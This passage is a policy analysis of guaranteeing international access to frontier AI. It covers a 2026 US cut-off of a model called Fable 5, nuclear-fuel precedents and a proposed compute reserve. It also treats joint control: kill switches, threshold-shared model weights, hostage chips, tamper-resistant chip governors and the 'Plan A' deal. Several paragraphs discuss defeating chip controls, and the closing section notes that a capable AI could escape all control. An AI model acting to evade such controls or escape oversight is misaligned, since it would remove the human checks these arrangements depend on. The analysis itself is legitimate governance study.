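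Foreign users were also lucky that Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from Americans. The shutdown therefore hurt American customers and one of the country's most valuable companies, which gave the government a strong reason to end it. The government began by restoring access for American institutions. If companies learn to verify nationality reliably, Washington could cut off foreigners alone and would be under much less pressure to let them back in.

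### What happened at Tarapur

India had a more formal guarantee. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States would supply all the enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, for 30 years. India promised to use only American uranium there and to allow inspections.

In 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied for peaceful research and which used American heavy water. In 1978, Congress passed a law ending nuclear exports, after a grace period, to countries that didn't open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused and argued that a new American law couldn't change the 1963 agreement. President Carter pushed through a last large sale in 1980, when the Senate supported him 48 to 46.

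Two years later, the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. France stopped in the early 1990s, when it too began to insist on full inspections, and China and then Russia took over. India lost its promised supplier but kept its reactors running because other countries made the same fuel.

India remembered this when it negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States between 2005 and 2008. It obtained American support for a fuel reserve that could last the lifetime of its reactors, and a promise that Washington would help find other suppliers if deliveries stopped. President Bush then told Congress that these were political commitments and not legally binding.

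The Americans had a serious reason to stop supplying fuel, because India had used foreign help to build a bomb. A state that cuts off access to AI can usually point to a real danger too, and the receiver has to judge whether that danger is the reason or an excuse. India had more time to respond than users of Fable 5, who had a few hours at most. A reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and Congress passed its law two years before the restrictions took effect.

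### A fuel reserve in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose supply fails for political reasons. The reserve, at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan, holds up to 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill the core of one large reactor. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation. The first uranium arrived in October 2019.

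A member state can buy from the reserve at the market price if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't get fuel elsewhere. It must have accepted inspections of all its nuclear material, and the IAEA must have no open questions about its compliance. The IAEA's governing board approved these conditions in advance, so the agency's head can release the fuel without a board vote on each case. The agency also arranged transit through Russia and China, because Kazakhstan is landlocked.

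The reserve would not have helped India at Tarapur, since India still doesn't accept inspections of all its facilities. It protects countries that follow the rules from suppliers that act arbitrarily, but it doesn't help a country whose suppliers object to its weapons programme, which is closer to China's position in AI.

### What a reserve of computing capacity would need

A similar reserve for AI would be an internationally owned data centre, outside the United States and China, that served countries whose access had been cut off without justification. Dennis and colleagues mention shared pools of computing power and regional "compute banks", though mainly to help poorer countries rather than to insure countries against a supplier cutting them off.

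Such a reserve would be much harder to maintain than a store of uranium, which can sit in steel cylinders for decades, because chips lose much of their value within a few years even if nobody uses them. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, the entire cost of the fuel reserve would buy 5,000 chips, with nothing left for a building or electricity. The reserve would probably have to rent out its machines in normal times and reclaim them in an emergency. The IAEA needed suppliers to fill its store only once, but a chip reserve would need a steady supply of new chips, most of which the United States could block.

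The reserve would also need models to run. The operator could use openly released ones, which in early 2025 were fairly close to the best closed models, according to Dennis and colleagues. A stronger version would require leading companies to deposit a sealed copy of each new model, which the operator could open only after an unjustified cut-off. American officials would reasonably see the deposit as an obvious target for Chinese spies.

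The hardest part may be the rule for opening the reserve. In June 2026, the US government said there was a security problem and Anthropic said it was minor. An international panel ruling on that dispute would have had to decide who was right within days, probably without seeing the government's intelligence. The guarantee is worth very little if every security claim justifies a cut-off, but ignoring all such claims might put a dangerous model back into service. A sensible compromise would be for the reserve to run the previous generation of models, which are less likely to share a flaw newly discovered in the latest one.

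Even a modest reserve could weaken the leader's threats. In the earlier example, a country that was suddenly cut off lost 10 in benefits and another 15 from disruption. If the reserve kept hospitals and power companies running and reduced the disruption to 3, the leader could demand at most 13 instead of 25. The country would benefit even if it never used the reserve. But the protection would be temporary, because the reserve would soon become outdated without new chips and models.

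### Agreements in 2025 and 2026

Governments have announced many agreements on chips and models, but few of them give the receiver anything it could enforce.

The closest thing to a general rule on access was the "AI diffusion rule", which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It divided the world into three groups to control exports of advanced chips and model weights, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply with it. A country that had planned its data centres around its place in the scheme could have relied on that plan for only four months.

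The United States then turned to deals with individual countries. In May 2025, it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States that were at least as large. American companies would run most of the Abu Dhabi campus, and every shipment of advanced chips still needed an American export licence. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the Emirati company G42 and the same number to Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had recommended such partnerships, with safeguards to ensure that neither country overtook the United States in computing capacity.

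The United States can't disable chips already in Abu Dhabi as easily as it can switch off an account, but it can still withhold further chips by refusing the next licence. The Emirates seem aware of this. Omran Sharaf, a senior official in their foreign ministry, said after the Fable suspension that trusted partners should help design the controls instead of having them "imposed", according to Ya Libnan.

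Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement in September 2025 that covers AI research and infrastructure but states that it isn't legally binding. The United States suspended it three months later in a dispute over other trade matters.

The EU and several European governments joined the American-led Pax Silica in late June 2026, while Washington was still restricting their access to frontier models. Membership evidently didn't include a right to use the models. After the suspension, Anthropic and the US government continued with a plan to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but the Commerce Department can stop the programme.

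China's access has been the least predictable. The United States effectively stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow them again. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026, the Commerce Department said it would review licences for these sales case by case and attach conditions. Chinese regulators also questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. A rival that expects to be cut off may refuse access even when it is available, because buying chips abroad takes business from its own manufacturers.

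### Dependence and proliferation

Critics of access guarantees mainly object that access makes the receiver dependent on the giver and that it spreads dangerous capabilities. Measures that reduce one of these problems tend to make the other worse.

The Fable suspension made the first objection hard to dismiss in Europe. According to Sevenard and Cook's *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the European Commission acknowledged in July that access to frontier AI is often decided through processes it could not see into. Konrad Rieck, a computer scientist in Berlin, wants Europe to build and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Fable and should secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments, backed by credible trade threats. Both views appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic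 shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada argues that Europe should support its own developers and also invite American companies to build data centres in Europe in return for robust access agreements. Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with more than 75% in the United States, and she wants its share to reach 20% within five years. She also wants middle powers to bargain together, using their control over parts of the AI supply chain.

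Data centres in Europe would not by themselves have kept Fable 5 running. The American order restricted users by nationality, not by where the servers were, so Anthropic would have had to cut off Europeans who used machines in Frankfurt too. A European government could have kept the model available only by seizing the machines with the weights still on them and finding people to run them. Threatening this might deter a long cut-off, but it might also persuade American companies to keep their best models at home.

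Many European companies seem willing to accept the risk. Analysts quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* say they still put performance before sovereignty when choosing suppliers. That can be reasonable for a company that can switch to another model in a week, but it is much less reasonable for an army.

The second objection is that access the giver can't withdraw may arm an enemy or a terrorist group. Dennis and colleagues point out that some capabilities become practically impossible to recall once they have spread widely. Giving resources to new developers could also increase competition at the frontier and tempt everyone to spend less time on safety. Promises of peaceful use can fail, as when India used a Canadian research reactor for its bomb. This objection is strongest for model weights and large numbers of chips, and weakest for narrow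 tools such as a medical model.

A mixed guarantee could reduce both problems. The leader could offer remote use of its best model and also hand over the weights of an older one as a fallback. If the best model is worth 100 a year to the receiver and the older one 80, the receiver loses only 20 a year if it is cut off. The older model would also be less dangerous if misused. But if progress speeds up until the best model is worth 1,000 and the fallback 100, the receiver loses 900. The fallback therefore gives good protection only while AI improves steadily, and rivals worry most about rapid progress.

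### The four questions

After a shift in power, the weaker side still has any chips on its territory, any weights it has copied and the people it has trained to use them, though these lose value as the leader's systems improve. A country that relied entirely on remote access keeps only the work it has already done.

If the stronger side cut off access, it would lose sales and the trust of other customers, and it might lose data centres in the receiver's country. Under a certification scheme, it could also lose export markets. In June 2026, the harm to American users and to Anthropic helped to keep the suspension short. The stronger side would lose much less if its government could exclude only foreigners, or if it earned most of its AI income at home.

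The weaker side would notice a complete cut-off immediately, though too late to prepare for it. A gradual breach would be harder to detect. The company could slow the service, quietly replace the model with a cheaper one or keep its best systems for its own government. Users can test whether a model has become worse, but they can't compare it with a system the company has withheld from them.

Remote access barely changes the shift in power toward the leader, because the leader keeps the systems and can refuse military uses. Chips and model weights reduce the shift by strengthening the receiver, which is why leaders are reluctant to give them to a rival. If the receiver must stop its own frontier work in exchange for remote access, the shift grows, because the receiver gives up its independent capability for a service the leader can switch off.

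## Joint control: arrangements that do not rest on a promise

When the United States cut off access to Fable 5 in June 2026, foreign governments could do nothing because they had no control over the machines that ran the model. Joint control would give them some, either by requiring several parties to agree before anyone can run the systems or by giving several parties the ability to stop them.

Joint control divides the means of power, such as data centres, model weights or the authority to switch them on, between rivals. The weaker side then depends less on the leader's promises, because the leader can't use its full strength without its rival's consent. Dividends, windfall payments and remote access share out what the leader earns or sells, but leave it in full control of its systems.

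### What a smaller shift is worth

In the worked example of a shift in power, the declining side could expect 4.0 from fighting now. If its rival's chance of winning was about to rise to 0.95, waiting was worth at most 3.16, so it fought. Suppose joint control holds that chance to 0.7. The rival could then take 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 by force in the next period. That leaves 4.4, which is worth 3.96 today. With all of today's gains added, waiting is worth up to 4.96, which is more than the 4.0 from fighting, so a deal is possible.

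| Rival's chance of winning next period | Value of waiting if its victory destroys 20% of the prize | Value of waiting if its victory destroys nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.16 | 1.45 |
| 0.7 | 4.96 | 3.70 |
| 0.6 | 5.68 | 4.60 |

If the rival can win without losses, a 0.7 chance that it wins is still too high, because waiting is worth only 3.7. Joint control would have to keep that chance below about 0.67. It therefore works better if it makes winning damaging to the winner as well as difficult, and a switch that disables the winner's data centres could do both.

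These figures are again upper limits. If the rising side had all the bargaining power, waiting would be worth only 3.16 even with the chance held to 0.7. The weaker side also needs a way to defend its share later, such as a veto it can use more than once.

### Switches, divided weights and hostages

Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" proposes two safeguards against a takeover by the project's largest member. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also keep a part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The draft treaty that accompanies the plan mentions neither safeguard.

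The effect of a kill switch depends on how many founders must agree to use it. If any one of the nine can stop the project alone, New Zealand could shut it down over the objections of the other eight. If six must agree, the United States and three allies could block a shutdown.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on controls built into AI chips, suggest that each chip should need a licence that expires. Each bloc of countries could then disable much of the others' AI computing capacity by refusing to renew the licences. They don't expect governments to do this often. The threat is meant to let a country that is falling behind make the leader slow down or share its technology.

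Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a secret so that a chosen number of people can recover it. The simplest case, which requires two people, uses a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one other point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. To require six people out of nine, the method replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

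Those six founders wouldn't have to include the United States. Six of its eight partners could decrypt the weights without it, even if it used its 52% of the votes to forbid this under the treaty. American negotiators would probably insist that decryption always required their part. The partners could accept that and still prevent the United States from decrypting the weights alone.

Dividing the weights protects a finished model, but the engineers keep what they learned by building it. A government with enough chips of its own could train another model. The partners therefore need some control over the chips too.

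One way to establish joint control is to put data centres within a rival's reach. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States could keep many of its AI chips somewhere it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitments, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

Chips make better hostages than money. The United States could leave chips abroad indefinitely because it could keep using them, but if it deposited money to be returned on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. A sum that seems enormous today might also be trivial to a country with very powerful AI, while the chips would probably become more valuable as AI did.

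The hostages would have to be very large. In the worked example, deterring the rising side took a loss of 0.9 if its victory was costly and 2.8 if it wasn't. Suppose half of its gains depended on chips abroad. If it were cut off from them, it would lose 0.9 if replacing them took about two periods, but 2.8 only if replacing them took nearly eight. A country whose AI systems could quickly design and build new data centres would replace them sooner than that.

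An aggressive United States might try to recover the chips by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on anyone, so the United States would have to strike the host and its main target at the same moment. The host might also be tempted to invent a breach as an excuse to keep the chips. It would be safer to let the host disable the chips but not use them.

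Governments could make the punishment automatic, so that it didn't depend on the host's willingness to act. The nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Because a veto could only block that vote, no country could use one to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic switch at a data centre would work without anyone's recognition, though a false alarm could do enormous damage before anyone corrected it.

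### Chips that enforce agreed limits

Aarne and Petrie's main proposal is to put each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that monitors it. The second processor could prove to other governments what kind of work the chip had done, without revealing the data. It could also block work that broke agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie call this technology flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it might take several years to develop.

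The chips could support two kinds of agreement. In the first, they only provide evidence, and governments punish violations themselves. In the second, they enforce rules that no government can change alone.

| | Evidence only | Built-in rules |
|---|---|---|
| How a government can leave | It stops providing evidence | It has to make new chips or defeat the controls on the old ones |
| How its rival can respond | It leaves too, immediately | It first has to free its own chips from the rules |
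| Main danger | Both sides start racing at once with all their chips | One side escapes the rules while the other is still bound by them |

Aarne and Petrie compare the two with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning a race is worth $W$. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. If one side breaks the agreement, the race resumes and ends in catastrophe with probability $d$. Otherwise the side that broke the agreement wins with probability $p$. The agreement is stable if breaking it is worth less than keeping it:

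$$W(1-d)p < 1$$

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as $p$ is below 0.74. A government would gain by cheating only if its odds of winning were better than about three to one. If inspectors can discover cheating quickly, the other side can respond before the cheater gets that far ahead.

The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, so even a small head start makes cheating worthwhile. It rises again to 0.75 if the chance of catastrophe is one in three. The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe that ruins everyone, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the limit in the first case would fall from 0.74 to 0.70.

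They conclude that an agreement based on evidence would probably be more stable than one based on built-in rules, although built-in rules sound stronger. A government that leaves an evidence-based agreement loses its advantage almost at once, because its rival can leave on the same day. With built-in rules, a government that had secretly freed its own chips might build up a long lead while its rival's chips remained restricted. It could then refuse to approve the updates those chips needed to keep working.

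Built-in rules would be better if a few hours of cheating could produce a decisive advantage, because even a same-day response would be too late. Aarne and Petrie didn't think this was very plausible in 2025, but it would become more plausible if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly.

Neither kind of agreement is possible until governments can check each other's computing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for each country only if it is confident enough that the other is also restrained. She doesn't think perfect verification is possible, and she thinks it is unnecessary as long as governments are likely to detect cheating and can make the consequences serious enough to deter it.

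Jeremie Harris, who advises the US government on AI risk, expects that a deadly AI accident might lead Trump and Xi to negotiate a halt. But he says in an interview, Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist yet. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up work on such technology now, although they aren't sure that slowing AI down would be wise. They argue that a government can't choose to make a deal in an emergency if nobody has built the means of checking it.

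### Commitments to restraint

A country that leads in AI would prefer to keep its advantage and promise not to abuse it. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a balance-of-power guarantee, which stops one country from getting far ahead, from a sovereignty guarantee, which lets it get ahead but stops it from threatening other countries' survival. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leading country might agree not to develop missile defences that would cancel out the others' nuclear weapons.

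Countries that are behind in AI have good reason to insist on a balance of power. Without one, they would be too weak to renegotiate if AI later produced a dangerous technology that the sovereignty guarantee didn't cover.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make a sovereignty guarantee believable, a strategy they call "restraint". The shift in power and changing intentions both make this difficult. A president who would never attack China might have a successor who would, or might change their own mind after gaining overwhelming power.

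Spending money to show good intentions doesn't solve either problem. A government that planned to dominate the world would also want to prevent its rivals from attacking first, so it would pay just as readily as a peaceful one. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a commitment is credible only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Damage to America's reputation is unlikely to be that great a loss, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest therefore take hostage chips seriously, even though they think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything so drastic today.

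The United States could also make an attack harder to order. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and close the exceptions that allow presidents to delay reports on covert operations. It would have to word such a law carefully, because an attack with AI weapons might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. The definition of a significant armed conflict in a 2014 bill would exclude such an attack, because it covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week.

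A more ambitious idea is to have the AI systems themselves refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Developers write documents, often called model specs, that describe how they want a model to behave. These could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, and training could make the model more likely to comply. If every American system reliably refused, the United States couldn't use AI to overthrow a foreign government.

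Patell and Guest give several reasons to doubt that such a guarantee is achievable soon:

- Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably.
- China would have to confirm that the United States had no secret model without the restriction.
- A restricted model could do ordinary research that led to a new weapon, or help to build an unrestricted successor.
- If the restriction had to survive through many generations of models, people might lose the ability to correct mistakes in it. Somebody could also use the same method to make much worse principles permanent.

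The United States could build restrictions into weapons instead. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which can fire only in response to an attack. These would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and neither side could fake an attack or hide one from them. Weapons that stop working outside a certain area would be simpler to make, because a weapon can determine its location much more easily than it can determine who started a war.

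Restraint can help even when it is only partly credible. In the earlier example, the declining side did better to wait if the chance of the worst shift in power was below about 48%. Suppose it puts that chance at 80% but thinks there is only an even chance that its rival would exploit the advantage. The chance of a shift that the rival exploits is then 40%, so waiting is better. Patell and Guest are most hopeful about cases like this, in which rivals are unsure both what AI can do and what the United States wants.

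### Plan A: a deal to reach superintelligence slowly

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) contains an unusually detailed plan for joint control. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks that people can't prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) but can delay it until the world is ready. *AI 2040* presents the group's recommendation, "Plan A", as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

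*Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal could work between governments that expect each other to cheat:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies can design or make these chips, and both governments send inspectors to them.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
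3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side can audit the other.
4. They raise the limit on what AI systems may be able to do together and at the same rate. Companies still train the models and sell their services around the world.

Developers also have to publish all their AI research, which lets dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. Finally, if the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's computing capacity, for example with kill switches. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

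Together, these two measures keep the shift in power small. Publication prevents either country from gaining much advantage in knowledge, and destroying the capacity built since the deal would bring both back towards their earlier positions. If this kept each side's chance of winning at one half, waiting would be worth up to 6.4 in the worked example.

Plan A also has to deal with power that comes from economic growth. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and the American grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. The two countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties can monitor. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but they have little say.

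#### Why the deal would decline

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the deal to last forever, and one of the plan's supplements covers the deal's decline. *Introducing Plan A* gives three main reasons to move quickly. Political relations may break down, as they did when Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023. A government may be using the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret military project, which the group thinks would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors can no longer keep track of everyone who might train one.

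The deal therefore gives the two countries perhaps one or two decades. In the scenario, they pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Around 2040, they give AI systems that all sides trust the final say on matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human governments still decide ordinary policy, but no leader can use those weapons to seize power.

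An AI system that nobody could bribe or threaten could enforce the deal, which would solve the commitment problem if it worked. Rivals would first have to agree that the system was trustworthy, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse. Plan A allows about a decade to reach that agreement, which seems short for such a decision.

#### Dividing space

Another supplement covers the division of space after superintelligence arrives, including what kind of auction should allocate galaxies. An auction suits a prize this large because the parties may want different parts of it. One country might bid for the nearest stars, while another might accept a much larger region farther away. But the result would depend on how much each could bid, so the rivals would first have to agree on their budgets. If the leader's budget reflected its power at that point, the auction would produce an outcome that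 the leader could have imposed without it.

#### Would either country sign?

*Introducing Plan A* expects China to accept an enforced tie because it is behind. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China sees itself as behind. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, while China leads in electricity generation, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. A reply defending the plan concedes that the argument that China would want a deal is much weaker if China catches up, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to want one.

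*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't agree to slow down if doing so leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to use the threat of throttling China's progress to encourage a deal that binds both countries. After Trump and Xi met in September, an opinion article in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, judged that the two governments were more likely to cooperate on reporting incidents than on limiting what AI systems can do.

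### Objections to joint control

The country that makes a control device might know how to defeat it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply one of two processors in every chip, and the chip would lock if their results differed, so neither bloc could exploit a weakness in its own processor. The arrangement might raise the cost of security from about 5% to 10% of the price of a chip. International inspectors could also take apart one finished chip in every thousand. If a manufacturer had altered a thousand chips, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one. Those odds are a useful deterrent, but a government might accept them if success meant winning everything.

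Vetoes can cause deadlock, and the party that suffers less from deadlock gains power over the others. If the machines keep running until everyone agrees to stop them, the leader benefits from delay. If they stop unless everyone agrees to continue, any member can withhold its consent until the others make concessions. If three blocs decide by majority vote whether to extend a licence, two could combine to make demands of the third.

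Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback in which small computations and already approved uses can always continue. Hospitals would keep their AI services while governments argued about the next training run. They also point out that some people would welcome the veto, because all the main powers would have to consent to AI development that could endanger everyone.

The critique of Plan A objects that the plan describes how the two countries could destroy each other's computers but not how they would settle disputes before doing so. In one episode, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The plan's defenders reply that open research and mutual vulnerability would be better than the present situation even without formal procedures, and that they would welcome a better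 institution. They may be right, but a government would want to know the procedure before it gave a rival the power to wreck its economy.

A government could also use the threat for purposes unrelated to AI safety. Suppose the American economy is worth 100 and the Chinese 80, and destroying all AI computing would shrink the American economy by 40% and the Chinese by 15%. China would then have the larger economy, 68 to 60. According to the critique, American leaders would foresee this and refuse to make themselves so vulnerable. The two sides could try to keep their dependence on AI similar, but that would require even more interference in each other's economies.

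Nuclear deterrence also has the advantage that radar can detect missiles in flight. Nobody has an equally clear signal that a rival's AI research has become dangerous, and experts often disagree. Wagman proposes that the two countries agree beforehand on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves, or an unusual jump in computing use. If the signs appeared, specific kinds of work would slow or stop before the dangerous capability arrived. Agreeing beforehand would reduce arguments in a crisis, though governments could still dispute whether the signs had appeared.

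Spreading capability to balance power creates dangers. If dozens of companies understand the best methods, more people can misuse them, and a secret project can learn from everyone else's published work. Plan A keeps advanced models inside monitored data centres and bans further releases of the weights of powerful models. But monitoring on that scale would let governments see much of what people did with AI. The critique calls this alarming when most business and politics might depend on AI. The reply argues that the alternatives would be worse, because fewer companies would have powerful AI and the public would know less about them. It adds that the plan could still work with much stronger privacy and without the ban on releasing weights.

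Finally, a much more capable AI might defeat all these arrangements. A government could use it to find weaknesses in the chips or take back its hostages before the host could react. The AI might also escape everyone's control, and then it wouldn't matter which countries held the switches. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that its safeguards couldn't contain a true superintelligence, so its plan has countries stop at roughly human level until they have better ones. Joint control can therefore protect a rival before superintelligence, but it can't guarantee anything afterwards.

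### The four questions

After a shift in power, the weaker side still holds what the arrangement gave it, such as a switch, part of a decryption key or its rival's data centres. Under Plan A, it also has its own frontier companies and the published research. These are worth much more than a promise or a frozen share, but only while the devices work and the leader still needs what they control. Restraint written into American law or American models gives the weaker side no control of its own.

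A leader that broke the deal could lose a large part of its computing capacity at once. This is a heavier penalty than any lawsuit or boycott, and it grows as the leader relies more on AI. It would no longer deter the leader if the leader had enough hidden chips, or could rebuild faster than its rival could exploit the damage.

As in a joint project, the weaker side would have a good chance of detecting a breach in the data centres it monitored, but not in a secret laboratory. It would also have trouble detecting a hidden weakness in a chip or a change in another government's intentions. Published research would help it judge what a secret project could do.

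Joint control is meant to make the shift in power smaller. Mutual vetoes, equal limits and shared research all do this if they work. Sovereignty guarantees don't reduce the shift but are meant to make it harmless. A control device that fails for only one side makes the shift larger, because the other side is still following the rules.
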